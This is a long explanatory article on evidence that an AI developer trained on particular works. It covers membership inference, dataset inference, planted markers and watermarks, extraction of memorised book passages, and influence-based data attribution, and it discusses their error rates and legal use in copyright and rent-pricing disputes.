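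The main comparison used 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not previously been trained on. Training once on one document in each pair raised its per-token probability by about 2% relative to the other document. The document used for training gained more in 85% of pairs. The average effect was therefore beyond doubt, but it was small compared with the random variation between documents. The AUC was 0.767, and at a 1% false positive rate the test detected only 3.8% of the documents used for training.

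Banaei and colleagues raised detection to 8.8% by allowing for how much the scores varied within each document. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31.4%, but this requires a good supply of unused documents of every kind. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were easiest to detect. Detection of scientific papers reached only 12.5% even with both improvements, and novels are probably closer to papers than to short posts in how hard they are to detect.

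A document is much easier to detect if it appears in the training data more than once. When Banaei and colleagues inserted a scientific paper once, twice, four times or eight times, they detected it in 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% of cases. The last three figures are rough, because each rests on only about 100 pairs. Even so, a test is much more likely to detect a bestseller copied across dozens of pirate sites than an obscure novel that appeared once.

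Most commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments, so the same detection rates may not apply to the latest chatbots. Duan and colleagues found that detection improved slightly with model size, but Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend when the amount of training data grew along with the model.

### Why the false positive rate is unknown

In all these experiments, researchers could measure false positives because they controlled what the model trained on. A claimant suing over a commercial model doesn't have that control. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that membership inference on ordinary documents is therefore unsound as proof, and that a better test would not fix this.

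To convince a judge, the novelist has to show that her novel's score would be unusual if the developer had not used the novel. The relevant false positive rate is the share of models, trained on the same data without her novel, that would still produce a hit. Measuring it would require training such models. She doesn't know the rest of the data or the exact training method, and even if she did, she couldn't afford to train them.

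Claimants can instead measure how often the existing model produces hits for other documents that the developer could not have used, but this rate may differ from the false positive rate for the document in dispute. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose a model that has never seen a certain document still has a 50% chance of giving it a low loss, because of accidents of training, but always gives every other unused document a high loss. A claimant who tests thousands of other documents will find no false positives, although the true rate for the document in dispute is 50%. Similarly, if the novelist's book quotes a folk ballad that appears on hundreds of websites, the model might produce a hit without having been trained on the book, and tests on other novels would not reveal this.

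Choosing better comparison documents helps only partly. A claimant can compare articles a newspaper published just before the developer stopped collecting data with articles it published just after, so that the two groups differ less. But the developer may have last visited the newspaper's site a year earlier, in which case it used neither group.

Another proposal is to test whether a model predicts a published work better than its unpublished drafts. A model may do so without having trained on the work, because the final version is usually more polished. Other people also write about a work once it is published, and the model may have trained on what they wrote. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict "Harry Potter" in the text of the novels far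 better than "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about a wizard called Leo Osborne. The same objection applies to the French novelist's case, since reviews of her book mention the village she invented.

The argument is convincing against a claimant who has access only to a finished commercial model, but weaker when a court can order more access. A model used to set rents may be small enough to retrain hundreds of times, so an expert with the company's data could train it repeatedly without a disputed lease and measure the false positive rate directly. But anyone with that access could also search the data for the disputed document, which makes the test less necessary.

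Retraining is still useful if the developer hands over a dataset without the novel and the claimant suspects that the dataset is incomplete. Models trained on that dataset show what loss to expect on the novel if the developer is telling the truth. If the real model's loss is far below all of theirs, something is probably missing from the dataset, but not necessarily the novel. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that neither model had trained on became more predictable because the new data contained other scientific papers. That increase was nearly twice the extra effect of training on a particular paper.

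Zhang and colleagues accept proof based on random markers planted before publication, or on long passages extracted from the model, because neither requires retraining the model.

### Testing a whole collection

A claimant with thousands of documents to test, such as a newspaper's archive or a library of pirated books, can make a weak signal clearer by averaging it over many of them. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed a way to do this for language models, called *dataset inference*. It compares the suspect documents with a similar set that the developer is known not to have used. The tester calculates several membership scores for every document, uses part of the data to learn how best to combine them, and checks on the rest whether the combined scores of the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

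In the OLMo experiment, the average difference between a used document and its unused partner was 0.0221 in logarithmic units per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. For a single pair, the random variation is therefore larger than the effect. Averaging 13 pairs reduces the standard error to 0.0309/√13 ≈ 0.0086, so the effect is about 2.6 times the error. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 pairs are enough to detect training 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the only reference model is the version the institute published before the final stage, the test needs 87 pairs.

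Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the two sets. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts. The model had trained on neither, but in more than 99.9% of trials the test reported that the papers had been used in training. Adding more papers would have made this wrong result look more certain.

Finding a similar enough comparison set is surprisingly hard. In an experiment described in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers randomly divided one author's blog posts on related topics, trained a model on one part, and still got false positives for posts it had not trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports a method that made no mistakes when the datasets were clearly different. When they came from the same source, it wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models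 in one setting and 3 of 20 in another, which is too many to support a serious accusation.

One way to create the missing comparison set is to have a language model write imitations of the suspect documents, but these differ from real text in ways that can hide the effect of training. In one set of trials in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), this method gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly every dataset the developer had used in training.

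*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more promising test, which uses random strings that already occur in the documents, such as hashes. For each one, the tester generates 127 new strings of the same type and compares the model's loss on all 128. If the model wasn't trained on the real string, that string should have the lowest loss only by chance, less than 1% of the time. This could work well for software and technical forums, but not for the novelist's book, which contains no random strings.

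Dataset inference is most convincing when the owner chose the comparison set at random before publishing anything. A company that writes exam questions could publish a random half of them and keep the rest private. If a model later predicts the published half better, differences in topic, date or style are unlikely to be the reason. However, the developer could have trained on forum posts in which students discussed the published questions, rather than on the company's own files. A newspaper that publishes everything it writes can't run this test because it has no private half to compare.

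### From a hit to a probability

If the test flags the novelist's book, the judge still has to combine that result with the other evidence. Suppose that before the test the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer used the book. The test flags 20% of used novels and has a 1% false positive rate. Out of 1,000 such novels, the developer would have used 100. The test would flag 20 of those and 9 of the 900 unused ones, so the chance that a flagged novel was used is 20/29, or about 69%.

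If the true false positive rate is 5%, the test flags 45 of the unused novels instead of 9. The chance falls to 20/65, or about 31%. In general, if π is the chance before the test, T the detection rate and F the false positive rate:

chance after a hit = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

| Chance before the test | Detection rate | False positive rate | Chance after a hit | Chance after no hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
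| 10% | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 1% | 30% | 9.7% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

An American court that has to decide whether the developer more likely than not used the novelist's work would rule for her if the probability of use is 69% and against her if it is 31%. With the same 10% starting probability and 20% detection rate, the probability falls to 50% when the false positive rate reaches about 2.2%. She would have to convince the court that the test's actual false positive rate is lower than that, but nobody can measure that rate for a commercial model.

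The third row uses the detection rate from the OLMo experiment with one threshold for all documents. Even with a nearly ideal reference model and a known false positive rate, a judge who saw a hit on a document seen once would put the probability that it was in the training data at 30%. A hit is much more useful when other evidence is strong. If the developer admits downloading a pirate library that contained the novel but denies training on it, the judge might put the probability at 50% before the test, and a hit would then decide the question on most assumptions about the false positive rate.

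The court should also ask how many works the claimant tested. A publisher that tests 2,000 novels that weren't in the training data, at a 1% false positive rate, should expect about 20 hits. Hits on ten chapters of the same novel aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because whatever produced a hit on one chapter, such as a much-quoted village name, may affect the others too.

### What a negative result shows

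A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. In the first row of the table, the test misses 80% of the novels that were used, so a negative result lowers the chance that the developer used this novel only from 10% to 8.2%.

Models that fit their training data very closely are an exception. The image classifier in Carlini and colleagues' experiment had learned its training images almost perfectly, so an image with a very high loss was almost certainly not one of them. Among the 1% of images with the highest loss, the simple test correctly identified every one as unused. Language models that see each document only once fit their training text much less closely, so a high loss on the novel would be weaker evidence that the developer hadn't used it.

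Later training can also weaken the signal. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Further training to make the model follow instructions weakened the signal much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

A small change to the text can also make a test miss a document that was in the training data. Duan and colleagues altered a tiny fraction of the tokens in documents that a model had trained on, and the tests then confidently classified them as unused. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased document may still contain the same sensitive information. Under copyright or data protection law, a novel with a few changed words or a patient's post with corrected spelling would normally raise the same legal issues as the original. The novelist should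 therefore test the edition that the developer probably had, including any scanning errors if it came from a pirate site.

A membership test can also fail where extraction would succeed, or succeed where extraction would fail. Hayes and colleagues found no link between the two in their models. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 training documents that their attack identified most confidently would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

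A negative membership test would therefore do little to help a developer rebut the presumption in the French bill. Tests that check whether a developer has removed data from a model have the same weakness.

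## Planted markers and text extracted from a model

Planted markers and extracted text avoid the unknown false positive rate that undermines the French novelist's membership test. A marker's false positive rate depends on the owner's random choice, not on how the developer trained the model. An extracted passage can be so long and specific that coincidence isn't a realistic explanation.

### The ranking test

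Suppose a newspaper generates 100 random strings of the same length. It picks one at random and hides it in the code of its web pages, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. It keeps the other 99 secret. Once a developer releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 100 strings. If the developer trained on the pages, the published string will probably have one of the lowest losses. If not, the model's losses don't depend on which string the newspaper picked, so the published string has a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest loss.

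If three markers are each drawn independently from a separate set of 100, the chance that all three come first in a model that wasn't trained on them is (1/100)³, or 1 in a million. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an owner draws one marker from N strings and counts a rank of k or better as a hit, the false positive rate is at most k/N. Stricter tests also miss more models that were trained on the markers. If each marker independently comes first in 60% of the models trained on it, all three do so in only about 22%.

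The guarantee holds for any model. Training may happen to give a model an unusually low loss on one of the 100 strings, but the newspaper had only a 1 in 100 chance of drawing that string. Privacy researchers already used such rankings to measure how much a model reveals about its training data, as *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains.

The owner must draw the string at random, and the choice must not affect what anyone else publishes. The novelist's invented village would fail the second condition even if she had chosen its name at random, because reviewers repeated it. A court also needs to know that the owner didn't test all 100 strings first and then claim to have published the one with the best result. To prevent this, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, have a trusted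 organisation issue the candidate markers and record a cryptographic commitment to the chosen one, so the owner can't change the choice later.

Suppose a judge initially puts the probability that the developer used the data at 10%, and the test detects half of all uses. A positive result raises that probability to 85% if the test's false positive rate is 1 in 100. If the rate is 1 in a million, the probability rises to 99.998%, and a mistake in the newspaper's records is then a more likely explanation for the result than chance.

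### How often a marker must appear

Mapmakers used to draw fictitious streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, which a partner team trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They put a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times. Two existing membership tests barely beat guessing on books without traps. For computer-generated traps, the best test had these AUCs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

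| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The best of these results, an AUC of 0.748, is modest. It means that about a quarter of unused traps scored better than a used one, so among 99 alternatives about 25 would typically rank ahead of the real marker. That trap also added 100,000 tokens to its book, roughly doubling the length of an average book in the experiment. Less predictable traps worked better, with AUCs of about 0.8 for the least predictable, which suggests that random strings make better markers than ordinary sentences.

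Larger models retain markers better. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights and mostly public training data. They used existing hashes from StackExchange posts as markers and compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same type. At a false positive rate of about 5%, detection became reliable once a hash occurred more than about 90 times. One long hash stood out by ten standard deviations though it occurred only 12 times, while two others that occurred many times, all in the same document, left a weak signal.

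A newspaper should therefore use a long string and put it once in each of several hundred articles, rather than hundreds of times in one article. In smaller experiments, Wei and colleagues found that marking more than 200 documents helped little. A novelist with one book can't spread the string across many documents unless pirates distribute copies of the book.

### Marks in the wording

A random string is easy to delete once someone notices it, so other methods spread the mark through the text. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword documents while favouring words selected by a secret key. This technique was first developed to mark the outputs of models. A model trained on the reworded text slightly favours the same words. The owner scores the model with the true key and with many unused keys. The true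 key's rank divided by the number of keys gives the *p-value*, the chance that the true key would rank at least this high if the developer had never used the data.

Earlier versions calculated the p-value from a formula that assumes the individual word choices are independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to reproduce that work and found signs that a particular model, text and key can interact in ways that break the assumption. Ranking the keys avoids this problem. In fine-tuning experiments on a model with 1.7 billion weights, marked text made up between 0.05% and 6.3% of the training tokens. Detection was close to guessing at the lowest exposures and perfect at the highest, though some of the results at the highest exposures rest on two marked and two unmarked cases. Loss-based tests usually did at least as well, but they used comparison data or extra models that a real claimant would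 seldom have.

Most of these tests need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text. The researchers drew 250 secret pairs of common words at random and edited exam questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They then asked each fine-tuned model to write 20,000 questions and checked whether the secret pairs appeared together more often than other pairs. Because the pairs were drawn at random, the test's false positive rate is known. The test found the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level. When the marked questions made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning tokens, the typical result was still significant for the two larger models but not for the two smaller ones.

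Li and colleagues insert invisible characters that leave the visible text unchanged, which would suit poetry better than a method that alters the wording. The characters form a cue and a reply, and the test is to prompt the model with the cue and check whether it outputs the reply. This detected 96.7% of uses with no false positives, but again was tested only in fine-tuning. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) reports a paraphrase-based mark that was still measurable after further general training on 5 billion tokens, but commercial models train on trillions of tokens.

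### The order of a list

Some datasets already contain a kind of marker in the order of their entries. If the questions in an exam file are in random order, a model that never trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on this, designed mainly to find out whether developers had trained on *benchmarks*, the question sets used to compare models. The test splits a file into 50 blocks, compares each block's probability in the published order with its average probability when shuffled, and checks whether the published order is more probable by a larger margin than chance would explain.

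Researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens that included ten benchmark files. Their test for whether a file was in the training data missed all three files that appeared once. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 1 in 50 billion. In further trials, the test began to detect files at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues applied the test to four public models and seven benchmarks and found one suspicious result, a p-value of 0.001. With 28 comparisons, the chance of at least one result that low is about 3% even if no model trained on any of the files, so they rightly call the result borderline. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged nearly all the models it examined, each with about 7 billion weights.

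Such findings are reliable only if the published order was random. Oren and colleagues' test flagged 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a popular benchmark, for models that could not have trained on them, probably because those files were not in random order. An owner can prevent these false positives by shuffling the file before release and recording that it did so. A developer that reshuffles the questions before training will escape detection, whether or not it meant to.

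### What defeats a marker, and what a hit proves

Repeating a marker makes it detectable but also easy to remove, because developers routinely delete duplicate text. Most delete only whole duplicate documents, so a string repeated across different articles remains, but some also delete repeated passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes markers whose copies differ slightly, but notes that a determined developer who knows about them could still remove them.

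Quality filters can also remove markers before training. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) found that random strings and repeated template text were each caught by at least one filter, while 25 short documents describing the same invented fact in different words passed them all. However, an invented fact is weaker evidence in court, because readers may repeat it and the model could have learned it from them. A newspaper can also hardly publish falsehoods to protect its archive.

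A missing marker is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the articles. The developer may have used them and removed the string, or the string may have appeared too rarely to leave a trace. A model may also be too small to store it, since the two numbers in the rent formula can't hold a random string.

A hit proves that the developer trained on some copy of the marked text, which may have come from the newspaper's site, someone else's blog, a public archive or a dataset that the newspaper licensed out. The newspaper can narrow this down by giving each licensee a different marker and changing the public one every month. If it opted out of text and data mining on 1 March, a hit on April's marker shows that the developer used text published after the opt-out. It doesn't show that the developer's crawler ignored the opt-out, because someone may have reposted the April article elsewhere.

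Nobody can mark data that is already public, and Huang and colleagues believe that every existing method of this kind has that limitation. The novelist could mark a new edition, but detecting that marker in a model would not show whether the developer used the 2019 edition.

### How likely a model is to repeat a passage

Extraction needs no preparation, so it works for old books too. A tester gives the model the beginning of a passage and sees whether it produces the rest. Because software usually picks each token partly at random, the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. The *extraction probability* is the chance that the model continues with exactly the right text:

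p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, then p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the passage should appear about once in 200 attempts. A tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate p in a single run, without making the attempts.

Long matches are unlikely to happen by chance because the number of plausible continuations multiplies with each word choice. If there were just two equally plausible words at each of 50 points, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible continuations. Someone who tried a million prompts would have about a 1 in a billion chance of getting the right one by luck. Zhang and colleagues give a similar rough bound, the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This bound fails for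 predictable text, such as "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4", and for text that the tester put in the prompt.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) checked for false positives using books that the models could not have memorised. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They tested about 62,000 overlapping passages from a novel published after the Llama 3.1 models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none had a probability above 1 in a quadrillion, which is a trillion times lower than the threshold. False positives from pure chance should therefore be extremely rare.

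### Differences between books and models

Cooper and colleagues ran the measurement on 200 books and 14 models with public weights. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. For three of the models, the table gives the share of each of two books that was in passages with an extraction probability of at least 1%. All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both books.

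| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, with some exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3 as a whole, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A defendant can therefore be right that memorisation is rare in a model even when a claimant produces a whole novel from it.

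The table also shows that failure to extract a book from a model is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Pythia was trained on *Harry Potter* but yielded almost none of it. The amount extracted also depends on the method. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Tests that count only exact matches miss some memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that long, nearly exact passages of books can also be extracted from deployed commercial models.

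A successful extraction shows that the model memorised the passage, and so that the passage was in its training data, but not that the developer had the whole book. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it could reproduce the parts of a Ta-Nehisi Coates book, and only those parts, that quote famous texts such as the King James Bible. A claimant should therefore extract unremarkable paragraphs from the middle of a book, which are unlikely to be quoted online. Even then, the extraction doesn't show whether the text came from a purchased copy or a pirated one. Whether memorised text makes the model itself an infringing copy is a separate legal question.

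Cooper and colleagues argue that the variation makes class actions poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because a result for one author's book is little evidence about another's. Their argument is convincing when the claim is that the model contains a copy. It matters much less when the claim is about downloading, since a list of pirated files can cover every author at once, as it did in the *Bartz* settlement.

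### Cost and access

| Evidence | Preparation | Access to the model | Approximate cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Insert it in 100 or more documents before release | Token probabilities | Scoring a few hundred short strings |
| Reworded text | Reword the collection before release | Token probabilities for the marked text | One pass through that text, scored with many keys |
| Word pairs | Edit the collection before release | Text only | 5,000 to 20,000 outputs |
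| Order of a list | Shuffle the list before release | Token probabilities | 65 files in a day, for a model with 7 billion weights |
| Extraction | None, but the tester needs the original text | Token probabilities to measure it, text only to demonstrate it | About three hours on one processor per experiment in Cooper and colleagues' study |

The random-string test, the least demanding in the table, is also the easiest for a court to order. A developer that withholds its training data as a trade secret would struggle to explain why it can't disclose its model's loss on 300 meaningless strings. The newspaper should submit all 300 without saying which three it published, so that the developer can't adjust the losses it reports.

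## Measuring how much training data influenced a model

Data attribution is the attempt to measure what difference a training text made to a model. A planted marker or an extracted passage can show only that a developer trained on the text. Under the U.S. Senate's pricing bill, the size of the difference wouldn't matter, because training on a single forbidden lease would breach the ban. It matters when a court has to decide whether the data harmed anyone, how much of a developer's revenue came from the data, or whether rents would fall if the developer removed it.

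Causation was one of the gaps in the case that a group of book authors brought against Meta. In its *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that market dilution should be measured against a world in which developers had not trained language models on copyrighted books, rather than a world without language models. Judge Chhabria presumed that a model trained only on public-domain books would lag well behind one trained on copyrighted books, but the plaintiffs gave him no evidence on this point.

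Vincent quotes press coverage in which an expert witness for Meta puts the effect of a single book on standard benchmarks at less than 0.06%, "no different from noise". The expert and the judge could both be right, since one book may add almost nothing while all the books together add a great deal. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) applies the same reasoning to damages. One work's share of a model's value is hard to determine, but it is much easier to show that the value depends on the works of claimants who own a large part of the training data.

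### Influence as a comparison with retraining

The *influence* of a training item on an output is how much that output would change if the developer removed the item and retrained the model. The output can be any number the model produces, such as a recommended rent or the loss on a passage of text.

Suppose a rent program has a single weight, a, and recommends rent = a × area. A landlord trains it on ten leases for 50-square-metre flats, nine of their own at $1,500 a month and one of a rival's at $2,500. The average rent is $1,600, so a = 1,600/50 = 32, and the program prices a 70-square-metre flat at $2,240. Without the rival's lease, a = 30 and the price is $2,100, which is $140 lower.

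Nobody can retrain a large model once for every item. An *influence function* estimates the change from the finished model instead:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × gradient of the output × inverse Hessian × gradient of the item's loss

A gradient measures how fast something changes as the weights change. If the program's loss on a lease is half the squared error, the terms are:

- **n**, the number of training items, which is 10.
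- **The gradient of the output.** Raising a by 1 raises the price of the 70-square-metre flat by $70, so this is 70.
- **The inverse Hessian.** The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. Here it is 50² = 2,500, so its inverse is 1/2,500. The sharper the curve, the less the weight moves when one item disappears.
- **The gradient of the item's loss**, which measures how hard the item pulls on the weight. For the rival's lease it is (1,600 − 2,500) × 50 = −45,000.

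The estimate is (1/10) × 70 × (1/2,500) × (−45,000) = −$126, which is 10% short of the true −$140. With 1,000 leases for flats of this size, the shortfall would be 0.1%.

The calculation is much harder for a neural network. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would contain 10^18 numbers, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which isn't true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a trained model's response to giving an item more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining, which is what a court would want.

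### Datamodels, TRAK and the test against retraining

*Datamodels* estimate influence without the formula. Researchers train many models, each on a random subset of the data, and fit an equation that predicts a model's output from the items in its subset. If models trained on a certain lease recommend rents $3 higher on average than models trained without it, the lease's estimated influence is about $3. Training so many models is expensive.

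*TRAK* (2023) describes a method that needs far fewer. The software calculates a gradient for every training item, randomly compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and applies a version of the influence formula to the short lists. The estimates are good only if the model behaves almost like a linear function near its trained weights.

Researchers usually judge such methods by the *linear datamodeling score*, which takes four steps:

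1. Choose random groups of training items to remove, each perhaps 1% of the data.
2. Predict the effect of removing each group by adding up its items' influence scores.
3. Retrain the model without each group and measure the actual effect.
4. Rank the groups by predicted effect and by actual effect, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the rankings agree exactly, and a score of 0 means they agree no better than chance. The score doesn't measure the size of the effects, so a method that exaggerated every effect tenfold could still score 1. A court calculating damages would need a separate check on the estimated sizes.

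### Accuracy and cost

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents the most accurate method for measuring the influence of fine-tuning data. The method works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each item's weight would have altered the final output. On a small image classifier with 1% of the data removed, it scored 0.96, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. It also predicted the size of the effects well. Its accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose to 20%.

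Measuring how much training data influenced one output costs three to five times as much as training the model once. For a language model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $300 million to $500 million per answer. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the cost for 500 outputs of a small language model by making 100 passes through the training run instead of 500. Their best score fell from 0.995 to 0.55. They also point out that one pass can measure the influence on any weighted sum of outputs, so a regulator interested in a city's average recommended rent, rather than the rent for each flat, would need only one pass.

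*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented MAGIC and compared it with three methods that need less computation by retraining a small language model 400 times. Other researchers have tried to measure influence in general training from scratch, which is much longer than fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a complete training run, and 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the numbers fixed that, but the resulting scores predicted the effects of retraining badly. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimated influence from changes in a model's internal activity. It took 9.9 hours on one chip for 500 outputs and outperformed every other method tested on general training.

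| Study | Model | Stage of training examined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma, 2 billion weights | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, 125 million | Fine-tuning | 0.98 with MAGIC, 0.18 to 0.39 with cheaper methods |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million | 100 steps of training from scratch | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86 million | All training from scratch | 0.17 to 0.22 |
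| Dagli and colleagues | 1.38 billion | All training from scratch | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.17 means that the predicted ranking accounts for about 3% of the variation in the actual one (0.17² ≈ 0.03). That may help an engineer choose data, but it is far too weak to support a finding that a particular book caused a particular output. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) calculated scores for a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but at that size they used a check that needs less computation than repeated retraining.

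### Tools that search for matching text

Another kind of tool looks for training text that resembles an output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest word-for-word stretches of an answer that occur in the training data and ranks the documents containing them by how well their words match. It is fast enough to search trillions of tokens, but small changes to the text can defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

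A match shows that the developer had the text and that the output resembles it, but not that the text caused the output. If a chatbot writes a sentence that appears in 300 property listings, the tool can find all 300, but removing any one of them from the training data probably wouldn't change the output. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of exam questions in training data. A similarity search found 90% of the copies of questions the model had memorised and 94% of the copies of questions it hadn't, so finding a copy didn't indicate whether it had affected the model.

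Training data may also influence an output without resembling it. In experiments on music models, *Computational Copyright* (2023) found almost no correlation between three measures of similarity and the effects of retraining.

*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) explains that infringement depends on similarity, while a scheme to pay musicians for training could depend on influence. Researchers and collecting societies have proposed paying authors based on attribution scores, but in *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found that a developer could reduce those payments through ordinary further training.

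### Single items and random variation

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. *f-INE* (2025) shows that this randomness alone can make a model's loss on a single item vary considerably between runs. Suppose the average recommended rent varies between runs with a standard deviation of $10, and removing one lease changes it by 5 cents. To measure that effect with a standard error of 2.5 cents, an expert would need about 320,000 training runs with the lease and as many without it.

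Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by holding the randomness fixed, so their method predicts what would have happened to one particular model. This seems the right comparison when a claimant complains about the model a landlord used. But Lee and colleagues found that the rankings of individual items in different runs were almost unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.09. A defendant could fairly say that the lease raised rents only because of the order in which the computer happened to read the file.

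### Duplicates and groups

If a dozen pirated copies of the French novel are in the training data, removing one would barely change the model, so each copy would have an influence close to zero. An expert should remove all the copies together, but finding them all isn't easy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that near-duplicates make attribution less accurate.

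Different items can also stand in for each other. Suppose a rent program receives two feeds of rivals' rents and two of rivals' vacancies, and it adds $100 to its recommendations whenever it has at least one feed of each kind. Removing any single feed changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, and the company's expert could truthfully testify that no single feed mattered. Adding up the scores would suggest that removing both rent feeds also changes nothing, but the $100 would disappear. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses an abstract version of this example.

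The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging what each feed adds to every possible combination of the others. Here each feed would get $25. The calculation requires a model for every combination, or 16 models for four feeds and more than a million for 20. The method could therefore divide responsibility among a few data suppliers, but not among millions of books.

Multiplying one book's effect by the number of books in a library does not give the library's effect. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the authors' books. At 0.06% per book, their combined effect would be about 40%, which is implausible because the model would have learned the same things from many of them.

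### Testing one dataset with full access

Claimants rarely have what these methods need. MAGIC requires the training data, the code and the checkpoints, so an outsider with just the published weights can use it only on their own fine-tuning.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the effect of a whole dataset anyway. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, legal scholar Sag discusses a study in which researchers asked models to fill in missing names in passages from 12,916 books. They estimated that a book's inclusion in Books3 made GPT models 21% to 23% better at this and several other large models 7% to 9% better, but they detected no effect for a small Llama model. Sag questions how much these gains mean, and recalling a character's name is certainly very different from writing a novel that competes with the original.

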